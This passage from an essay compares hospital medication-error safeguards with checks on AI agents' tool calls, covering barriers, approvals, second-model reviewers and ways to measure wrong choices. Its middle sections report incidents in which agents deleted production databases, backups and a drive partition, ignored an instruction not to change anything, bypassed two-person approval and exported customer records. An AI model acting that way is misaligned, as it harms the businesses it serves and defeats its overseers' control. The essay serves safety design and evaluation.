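Prescribers answered about 724 alerts for every error intercepted. If each alert took ten seconds, they spent about two hours per error. But the hospital had introduced the alerts to keep patients' problem lists complete, so intercepting the errors took no extra time.

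The yield looks lower without the 100 cases that involved fluticasone and its nasal form, which are two versions of one drug. Alerts for the other drugs caught 76 errors, or roughly one per 1,600 alerts. The yield also varied enormously between drugs. Nitroprusside, a rarely used drug for dangerously high blood pressure, triggered 19 alerts, and six of them stopped a mix-up with nitroglycerin. The cholesterol drug simvastatin triggered 13,625 alerts, and one of them stopped an error. A check catches far more errors per alert when it is placed on an option that people seldom need and sometimes pick by accident.

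Only three of the 39 intercepted pairs appeared on the most widely used list of confusable names, so labels based on such a list would not have helped with the other 36. Some of those may not have been name confusions, since atorvastatin and multivitamin, for example, look little alike. But the alert worked whether the prescriber misread a name or clicked on the wrong line.

Nobody knows how many errors the alerts missed. A doctor in a hurry is more likely both to pick the wrong drug and to click OK without thinking. The alert also did not appear if the patient had a condition that the wrong drug treats. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how many of the 176 prescribers would have noticed the mistake without the alert.

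ISMP recommends a similar question at the drug cabinet. Before the drawer opens for a paralysing drug, the screen prompts the user to enter what the drug is for and whether the patient is on a ventilator. This prompt might have stopped the nurse in the Vanderbilt case.

### Overrides and workarounds

The usual objection to checks like these is that people stop paying attention to them. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 ways staff at five hospitals got around barcode scanning. Nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on carts, door frames and their own belt rings. Some scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet, or left the computer in the corridor, where they couldn't see its warnings. In a month of records from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the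 drugs they gave.

On the Dutch wards, nurses scanned only 55.9% of drugs and 13.6% of patients' wristbands. When they skipped the wristband, the scanner couldn't detect that they had the wrong patient.

Alerts about drug names have the same weakness. *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* (Campmans, van Rhijn and colleagues, 2018) surveyed Dutch pharmacy staff whose software showed warnings about eight confusable pairs, which they could dismiss with one click. Of the 230 who had noticed the alerts, about 75% said they checked the drug in response, and 15% said they ignored the alert because they were sure they had the right one. Only 9% said that an alert had ever prevented a wrong drug. The answers are self-reported, and fewer than a quarter of the pharmacies took part, so the true share who ignore the alerts could well be higher.

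Many workarounds are sensible responses to bad design. Koppel and colleagues traced them to 31 causes, including smudged barcodes, chewed wristbands, flat batteries and carts too big for the patient's room. The overrides they counted often happened because the nurse couldn't scan the drug, not because she ignored a warning. Fixing those faults should raise the scanning rate without reminding nurses about safety. Pharmacists interviewed for *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology* were more willing to scan when the barcodes worked and when scanning saved them a manual check by a colleague.

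Another approach is to interrupt people less. The Dutch software covers only eight pairs of names because its designers feared staff would ignore a longer list. Even among those eight, 97% of respondents wanted the alert for dexamethasone and dexamphetamine, but only 68% wanted the one for hydrochlorothiazide and hydroxyzine, perhaps because Dutch pharmacies dispense hydrochlorothiazide so often. Several pharmacists said the doctor had usually made the error already, so the alert should appear on the doctor's screen.

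Norman accepts that people disable forcing functions that annoy them. Some train drivers, for example, tied down the switch that was supposed to stop the train if they collapsed. He admires the staircase gate because it makes people notice they are leaving the ground floor but doesn't annoy them so much that they prop it open.

### Six checks on one tool call

A barcode scanner compares the drug with a doctor's order. An agent's software often has no equivalent of that order, only a request in ordinary language and the tool call the model wrote. Any check on the call therefore needs information about which tool is right that doesn't come from the model's choice.

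Suppose a user asks an agent to "clear out" the customers who left last year. The agent can call archive_record, which hides a record but keeps it, or delete_record, which erases it. The user wants the records archived, but the agent calls delete_record.

| Check | How it would apply to delete_record | Wrong deletions that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter that only the right tool accepts | The call must include the number of a customer's erasure request | The agent finds a genuine number and misuses it |
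| A precondition | The record must have been in the archive for 30 days | Somebody still needs an old archived record |
| A stated purpose | Software compares the purpose with the tool's effect | The agent misunderstood the purpose |
| A preview | The screen lists the records and says that nobody can restore them | The user doesn't read the list |
| Delay or undo | The software hides the record for 30 days before erasing it | Nobody notices in time |
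| Human approval | The call waits until a person approves it | The person approves out of habit |

The special parameter is the closest match to an ENFit connector, but it is easy to get wrong. If delete_record only requires the word "confirmed", a model that has already chosen the tool will supply it. An erasure request number works better because it has to come from somewhere else and software can look it up. Giving users and channels different kinds of ID would help only a little with the notification tools. Software could reject a user's ID passed to notification-send-channel, but a model that has chosen that tool will probably fill in a channel's ID.

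Preconditions can also be used to hide tools from the menu, as in the causal filtering experiments, but here the tool stays visible and the software refuses the call if the conditions aren't met. The refusal message can include the correct step: "This record is active. To hide it, use archive_record." Without the waiting period, the agent could archive the record and delete it a second later, which would satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose. A precondition can't stop the agent from confusing two tools when both are allowed, as with the two notification tools.

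Requiring an agent to state its purpose is modeled on the indication alert, which worked because the patient's diagnoses were listed before the doctor chose the drug. If a model picks delete_record and then explains why, its explanation will tend to justify deletion. The software should therefore record the purpose before the agent chooses a tool, for example by having the user pick "hide" or "erase". This would catch a slip, in which the agent means to archive a record but writes the wrong tool name. If the agent supplies the purpose and misreads "clear out" as "erase", the purpose will match the tool and the check will miss the error.

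A preview gives the user a chance to catch that misunderstanding. Norman points out that people confirming a command tend to think about the action rather than the thing they are acting on, so he recommends displaying both prominently. "Erase 312 customers and their invoices permanently?" is much more useful than "Continue?". The software should take the numbers from the database, since a summary by the agent could repeat the agent's own mistake.

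### Time to change one's mind

Norman calls undo perhaps the most powerful way to limit the effects of errors. People often realise their mistake soon after making it. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* (Waterson, Al-Jaber and colleagues, 2020) reports 10,017 cases in a year at a hospital in Riyadh in which staff chose the wrong drug on an infusion pump and cancelled it themselves, after 27 seconds on average. The pump's records don't include errors that people never noticed, and the lead author works for the manufacturer, but the result suggests that even a one-minute delay can be valuable.

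A delay helps only if someone is watching. The nurses were standing at the pump, but people use agents partly so that they don't have to watch. A 30-day delay before deletion suits an agent better, because it gives users time to notice that the record is gone. Messages are harder to undo. Holding a channel post for a minute gives the sender a chance to cancel it, but deleting it after colleagues have read it doesn't make it private again.

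Developers also have to build in a way to undo an agent's actions before it takes them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents involving chatbots and agents. In one, a coding agent used an access token (a software key) that a company had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletion, and the agent erased the company's live database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. In another, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing temporary files when it deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

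Both agents could destroy what was needed for recovery. A token that could only manage domains would have blocked the deletion, as an ENFit connector blocks a misconnection. A backup the agent could not access would have let the data be restored.

Instructions are a poor substitute for barriers. One company's founder told Replit's coding agent not to change anything, and it deleted the production database anyway. A prohibition in a prompt is only one part of the context that shapes what the model does, so it belongs near the bottom of ISMP's ranking of safety measures, with policies and reminders to be careful.

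### How many approvals can a person read?

Norman explains that confirmation prompts help people catch slips but do little to catch mistakes. Someone who pressed the wrong key is surprised to see the prompt. But if they meant to close a window, they expect the prompt and agree to it without noticing that it's the wrong window. When a person is asked to approve an agent's irreversible call, they didn't choose the call and may have no clear expectation to compare it with.

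The number of requests matters too. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 requests a month to archive a record and 200 to delete one. If it deletes the record in 0.5% of the archiving cases, it will make 50 wrong deletions a month.

| Calls that need approval | Approvals per month | Wrong deletions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving and deleting | 10,200 | 50 (1 in 204) |
| Deleting only | 250 | 50 (1 in 5) |

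Under both policies, a person reviews all 50 wrong deletions, but the second requires only about a fortieth as many approvals. A reviewer who finds an error in every fifth request has good reason to keep reading them. Nitroprusside had a high yield for the same reason. The second policy doesn't catch cases where the agent archives a record that the user wanted deleted. That error is usually easy to fix, but it may be more serious if a customer had asked a company to erase their data.

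Wang and colleagues describe several ways approval fails. An agent can skip the step, or the step can be missing for the one operation that needed it. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records because the export didn't require approval. An agent can also inherit a person's authority. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours.

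Users can also get into the habit of approving an agent's calls without reading them. Wang and colleagues take this point from earlier research on people who check automated recommendations. Their own incidents show how checks fail, but not how often checks fail or how many wrong actions they prevent. The incident databases they used record only failures that became public, which leaves out careless approvals of harmless calls and wrong calls that an approval step stopped.

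A company could measure how often its users approve agents' calls without checking them by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that any attentive user would refuse. If 15% of hospital pharmacists ignore an alert about eight pairs of drugs, users who approve agents' calls all day are unlikely to do better.

### When a model checks a model

A second model could review each call instead of a person. It doesn't get bored, and it can read thousands of requests a day. But the reviewer is useful only if it notices the errors that the first model actually makes:

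$$P(\text{wrong call runs}) = P(\text{wrong call}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses it} \mid \text{wrong call}).$$

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its calls wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of errors in general. If it also missed 10% of this agent's errors, only 0.2% of calls would be uncaught errors. Now suppose that half of the agent's errors come from a misleading tool description, and that the reviewer, a copy of the same model, misses all of those. The reviewer then misses 55% of the agent's errors (all of one half and 10% of the other), and 1.1% of calls are uncaught errors. Testing the reviewer on errors from some other source would not reveal the problem.

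Something similar happens with people in hospitals. ISMP asks for double checks to be independent, but Koppel and colleagues found that some second nurses confirmed a high-risk drug without looking at it.

Using another company's model as the reviewer should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because most of the seven models that Blankenstein and colleagues tested preferred the same tools. It may be more effective to show the reviewer the user's original request and a software-generated list of what the call would change, instead of the tool's description. The 30-day rule for delete_record goes further because it depends only on the record's date, so a misleading description cannot affect it.

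## How to measure wrong tool choices

To decide which calls should have a barrier, a developer needs to know how often the agent picks each tool by mistake. This requires counting both the errors and the occasions on which they could have happened. Hospitals and regulators have collected error reports for decades, but most errors go unreported, and the reports don't include the number of occasions on which an error could have happened.

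### Why reports can't give a rate

*Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and Merchant, 2024) compared the errors that auditors found at two children's hospitals with the hospitals' own incident reports. Staff had reported 36 of the 11,302 prescribing errors and none of the 2,883 errors in giving drugs.

An error reaches the reporting system only if somebody notices it and reports it. In *What are incident reports telling us?*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues measured how often each happened at two hospitals in Sydney. Of 539 prescribing errors that were likely to harm a patient, staff noticed about 118 and reported about seven. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate at audit, so ranking the two by their reports would have put them in the wrong order. ECRI's *Why benchmarking error rates is never a good measure of performance* repeats ISMP's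 advice never to compare organisations by their medication error rates, partly because organisations define and detect errors differently.

Reports also lack a denominator. The FDA warns that its database of reports can't show how often a medication error occurs. Publicity can affect whether people report a problem, and a patient and a manufacturer sometimes report the same event. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* adds that common products may get more reports because more people use them. A list of confused names gives even less information because it doesn't show whether people confuse a pair once in a hundred orders or once in a million.

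Complaints about an agent have the same gaps. Users will probably complain if an agent posts their private message to a whole channel, but they may never find out if it searches the wrong database and returns a plausible answer.

### Which opportunities to count

The same errors can give very different rates, depending on which orders they are divided by. In Chicago, Lambert and colleagues reviewed 16 cycloserine orders, and 11 of them (69%) were apparently meant for cyclosporine. But the hospital system had about 17,600 cyclosporine prescriptions over the same period, so people who wanted cyclosporine picked cycloserine only about 0.06% of the time.

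The first figure helps in deciding where to put a check, and the second shows how rarely people who want cyclosporine go wrong.

For an agent, an opportunity for error is a step at which it has to choose a tool. Counting errors per task is cruder than counting them per opportunity, because a task with 20 steps offers more chances to err than a task with two. Counting errors per call misses the steps at which the agent should have called a tool but didn't.

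### Comparing orders with diagnoses

*Automated detection of wrong-drug prescribing errors* (Lambert, Galanter and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that looked for errors nobody had reported. The program checked whether a patient's billing records contained a diagnosis that the ordered drug treats, or whether the patient had already received another drug for the same purpose. If neither was true, it searched for a drug with a similar name that did fit the patient's diagnoses. An order for hydroxyzine would look suspicious if the patient had no record of itching or anxiety but did have high blood pressure, which hydralazine treats.

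The program flagged 2,404 of 488,481 orders. Clinicians reviewed the records for 506 of the flagged orders and confirmed errors in 61, or 12.1% of those reviewed. The table groups the results by how similar the two names were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column applies the confirmation rate at each of the study's ten similarity levels to all orders flagged at that level.

| Similarity of the names | Orders flagged | Reviewed | Confirmed errors | Estimated errors among all flagged |
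|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38–0.49 | 2,105 | 285 | 14 | 94 |
| 0.49–0.61 | 241 | 164 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.61–0.76 | 58 | 57 | 40 | 41 |

These estimates add up to about 140 errors. Lambert and colleagues got a total of 290 by applying the overall 12.1% to every flagged order. That is too high, because the reviewers checked nearly all the flags with very similar names but only about one in seven of those with the least similar names, where errors were much rarer. The share of flags that were real errors is probably closer to 6%.

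A flag was much more likely to be right when the names were very similar. Each review took 3.3 minutes, so clinicians spent less than five minutes per error found in the bottom row, but would need more than an hour per error in the top row. Yet the top row may contain about two-thirds of the errors. That estimate comes from only 14 confirmed cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from half to three-quarters. Even at half, a hospital that searched only for very similar names would miss many of its mix-ups. Nine of the 29 confused pairs had never appeared in a published case report.

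The method covers a small part of prescribing. The researchers left out drugs with many uses, such as steroids and painkillers, because some diagnosis in the record would nearly always fit. They also left out drugs that a patient was prescribed more than once and patients with few billing records, which reduced 5.7 million orders to the 488,481. The estimated 140 errors come to about 0.3 per thousand of those orders. That rate excludes errors the program missed, which the researchers had no way to count.

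### Orders withdrawn and replaced

*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called retract-and-reorder. A program searches the order log for cases where a clinician places an order, soon withdraws it and quickly places another with one detail changed. The changed detail indicates the kind of error, such as the wrong patient, drug or dose.

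In one health system in 2018, clinicians withdrew 385,965 of 21.4 million orders within 30 minutes. To learn how many such orders had been errors, researchers phoned clinicians within six hours and asked open questions. When the clinician had changed how often the patient should take a drug, the original order was a real error in 130 of 151 cases (86%). In other cases, a clinician may change an order because new test results have arrived or two versions are equally good.

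Interviewing clinicians soon after an error can also correct beliefs about causes. In the interviews, interruptions explained 80.6% of the wrong-patient errors. Clicking on a neighbouring name in a list explained only 10.6%, although focus groups and surveys had suggested it was the cause.

Spector and colleagues don't count wrong-drug errors separately, and the 86% may not apply to those errors. In the indication-alert study by Galanter and colleagues, reviewers used a stricter standard and confirmed only 24% of the abandoned orders they checked. They had to exclude cases where the prescriber was working through an alphabetical list of a patient's existing drugs, because metronidazole might follow metformin only through alphabetical order.

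Like the count of changed orders in the study of 42 children's hospitals, this method finds only errors that somebody caught.

### Searching an agent's logs

For agents, a record of what the user wanted can serve the same purpose as a diagnosis. It should come from somewhere other than the agent, such as the user's words, the category of a support ticket or the button the user clicked. A program could flag a call when the tool doesn't fit what the user wanted and another available tool does. As with drugs, this should work best for tools with few uses, such as one that issues refunds, and badly for a tool that runs any command, since almost any purpose would fit it.

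The counterpart of a withdrawn order is a call that somebody undoes or follows with a similar one.

| Pattern in the log | Possible error | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates an event, deletes it and updates an existing one | It should have called update_event first | The user changed the request |
| The agent calls two similar search tools with the same query | The first was the wrong tool | The task needed both |
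| The user restores a record that the agent has just archived | The user wanted something else done to it | The user changed their mind |
| The user repeats the request in different words | The agent did the wrong thing | The service was down |

Since agents work quickly, a limit on the number of steps between the two calls may suit them better than a limit in minutes. The window should be longer for user corrections, which are especially useful because they include errors the agent didn't notice. But searching for undone calls will tend to miss some of the most harmful errors, because nobody can undo them.

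Developers, unlike hospitals, can also restore the context exactly as it was before the wrong call and run that step again 100 times. If the model picks the wrong tool 90 times, something in the menu or the request reliably leads it to the wrong tool. If it does so only twice, the original error was a rare result of random sampling.

Using both searches gives a rough idea of how many errors they miss. If one method finds $n_1$ errors, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same errors, the estimated total is

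$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The National Academies cite a study that found 617 cases of harm from drugs. Reviewers reading patients' charts found 65% of them, a computer search found 45%, and both methods found only 12%. Estimating the total from this overlap gives about 1,500 cases, so the study may have missed more than half. But the estimate assumes that the two methods find cases independently. If each method is good at finding different kinds of cases, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

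Reviewing a random sample of calls avoids that assumption but is slow. If one call in a thousand is wrong and each review takes 3.3 minutes, a reviewer would need about 55 hours to find each error.

### A test protocol

Errors are much easier to count in a test, because the developer decides in advance which tools are acceptable. Anthropic recommends basing test tasks on real uses. One of its examples of a weak task is a request to search the payment logs for "customer_id=9182". A stronger version describes a customer who was charged three times and leaves the agent to work out what to look up. Some tasks should also leave out necessary information. Albayaydh and colleagues cite research in which models tended to make up missing values instead of asking for them.

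Each step needs a set of acceptable tools, because there is often more than one good way to do a task. For an ambiguous request, the set should include asking the user. Two people should write these sets independently before they see what the agent did, and a third should settle any disagreements. The clinicians who reviewed flagged drug orders disagreed in only 31 of 506 cases, but they had seen which drug the program singled out, and this may have influenced them.

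The results go into a table with a row for each tool that a request needs and a column for each thing the agent does. Here is an invented example with 1,000 runs per row:

| The request needs | Agent calls notification-send-user | Agent calls notification-send-channel | Agent asks the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| notification-send-user | 985 | 9 | 6 |
| notification-send-channel | 30 | 960 | 10 |

The agent has a higher error rate on requests for channel posts (3%) than on requests for private messages (0.9%). But if 99% of real requests are for private messages, then out of 10,000 requests the agent would wrongly post about 89 private messages to a channel and correctly make 97 channel posts. Nearly half of its channel posts would be errors, as most of the cycloserine orders were.

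To find the cause of the errors, the developer can run the same tasks twice and change one thing.

| What changes | What stays the same | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Descriptions, parameters, order and menu | Update any description that mentions an old name |
| Descriptions | Names, parameters, order and menu | Keep the facts the same when testing only the wording |
| Position | All the text | Put each tool in every position equally often |
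| Menu | The text of the remaining tools | Keep an acceptable tool on the menu |

It also helps to run the original version twice, since that shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

If the agent searches for tools, the developer should record whether each search found an acceptable one and score the agent's choice separately. Scoring the choice only when the search succeeded can be misleading, because those requests may be easier. A fairer test includes an acceptable tool among the options every time. Runs with no acceptable tool among the options need a separate score.

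Errors also differ in how much harm they do. One way to combine them is

$$H = \sum_{a,b} N_a \; c(a \to b)\; s(a \to b)\; u(a \to b),$$

where $N_a$ is the number of requests that need tool $a$, $c(a \to b)$ is the share for which the agent calls $b$ instead, $s$ is the severity of that error, and $u$ is the share of such errors that nobody reverses in time. Suppose an agent wrongly archives 100 records, with a severity of 1, and users fail to restore 10% of them. That contributes 10 to the total. Two wrong deletions with a severity of 100 and a 50% chance of recovery contribute 100. The severity scores are matters of judgement, so the developer should publish the plain counts as well.

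### How many runs are enough?

Rare errors take a lot of testing. To compare error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent opportunities. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 1 to 0.5 errors per thousand, the answer is about 47,000 opportunities per version, in which the developer would expect about 47 errors with the old version and 24 with the new one.

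| Starting error rate | Opportunities per version to detect a halving | To detect a fall of one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 430 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 4,700 | 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 353,000 |

Running the same tasks under both the old and new names can reduce the number of runs needed, because only tasks that fail under one version and not the other count as evidence. In the best case, every task that fails under the new names also fails under the old ones, and about 16,000 pairs of runs are enough to detect a fall in failures from 1 to 0.5 per thousand runs. If failures under the two versions are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

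A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$ as the highest rate that is still plausible. An agent that makes no errors in 300 runs could still have an error rate of 1%, and it takes about 3,000 error-free runs to rule out rates above one per thousand.

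### Repeated runs of one model

All these calculations assume that runs are independent. Repeated runs of one model on one task are not independent, because the model processes the same text with the same learned parameters each time. If a request leads to a wrong tool choice once, it will probably do so again.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per task. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if every task has the same chance of failing and 1 if each task either always fails or never does. Dividing the total number of runs by $D$ shows how many independent runs they are worth. The table does this for 470 tasks with 100 runs each.

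| Correlation between runs of a task | Design effect | What the 47,000 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 47,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 4,300 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 930 |
| 1 | 100 | 470 |

Repeating the tasks makes the estimated error rate look more precise than it is, though it doesn't bias the average. If the correlation is 0.5, a developer who treated the 47,000 runs as independent would report a margin of error about seven times too small.

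Adding tasks is usually better than adding runs of the same tasks. At the same correlation, five runs of each task give about as much information as 780 independent runs, and more repeats could never raise that above 940. A few repeats are still useful because they reveal the correlation and show which tasks fail only occasionally. New tasks help less if they only reword old ones.

In a paired test, the developer should calculate the change in error rate for each task and treat the tasks, not the runs, as the sample. Differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out, and the remaining uncertainty depends mostly on how much the effect of the new names varies from task to task.

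The same problem affects logs from real use. A thousand customers may run copies of one model on similar tool menus, so a single confusing pair of tools could produce most of a month's errors. Clinicians' errors also cluster. Spector and colleagues calculate that a trial of a measure to prevent wrong-frequency errors would need about 61,000 orders, but they set the design effect to 1, which makes no allowance for clustering. If some clinicians make more of these errors than others, a trial that assigned clinicians, rather than individual orders, to each group would need more orders.

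### What benchmarks record

*ToolMenuBench* comes closest to this protocol. Babu and Iyer kept the tasks, models and prompts the same and changed only the menu. At each step they recorded which tools were visible and which one the model called, so readers can use the logs to tell a failed search from a bad choice.

However, the main results don't report how often the right tool was visible, and they count wrong-tool calls per task instead of per opportunity. Agents made 2.78 wrong calls per task with the full menu and 2.56 with the five-tool keyword menu. Readers can't convert these counts into error rates without the number of steps. An agent that gives up early makes fewer wrong calls, and one that repeats the same wrong call five times adds five errors for one confusion.

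The benchmark is also smaller than its 26,460 runs make it look. They cover seven models, seven settings, three catalogue sizes and six filters, with only 30 tasks for each combination. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 made no wrong-tool calls in 90 runs with the causal filter. If those runs were independent, it could plausibly still fail on up to about 3% of tasks. But they were 30 tasks repeated at three catalogue sizes, so the limit could be as high as 10%.

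Other benchmarks report less about wrong tool choices. Albayaydh and colleagues report that models on the Berkeley leaderboard averaged about 77.5 incorrect calls in a dedicated function-calling mode and 21 with ordinary prompts. They don't say how many calls the models attempted, and the errors seem to concern the number of calls rather than the choice of function. Their synthesis also groups choosing the wrong function with inventing function names. The benchmark by Yu and colleagues combines wrong names with missing information. The F1 score in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* doesn't show which tool the agent called or which one it should have called instead.

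Benchmark developers could fix most of this without running new tests by publishing the available tools, the acceptable tools and the agent's call for every step. Other researchers could then calculate the error rates themselves.

### Checking a test against real use

Clinicians' results on laboratory tests of drug names partly predict the errors that pharmacies record, and a developer could check a tool test in a similar way. The test should use the same model and menu as the live agent, and the developer should write down its predictions before looking at the logs. The predicted overall error rate is

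$$\hat r = \sum_a w_a \, c_a,$$

where $w_a$ is the share of real requests that need tool $a$, and $c_a$ is the share of test requests for that tool on which the agent chose wrongly.

The developer would then review a sample of real calls, including some that neither log search had flagged. If the test predicted two errors per thousand and the review found six, the test requests were probably clearer than real ones, and adding requests from the logs to the test should help. The test should also predict which tools cause the most errors, since a match on the total alone may be luck.

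Comparing individual tools takes a lot of data. At one error per thousand, 100,000 opportunities would produce about 100 errors, an average of fewer than two per tool on a 58-tool menu. A million would produce about 17 per tool, but the reviewers would still have to find them. If the company changed the model in the meantime, the earlier errors would have come from a different agent.

A company that publishes an error rate from real use should say how many opportunities for error it covers, which model and list of tools the agent used, how the company found the errors and how many it thinks it missed. Otherwise, a company that reviews randomly chosen tool calls could look worse than one that only counts complaints, even if the first company's agent makes fewer errors.
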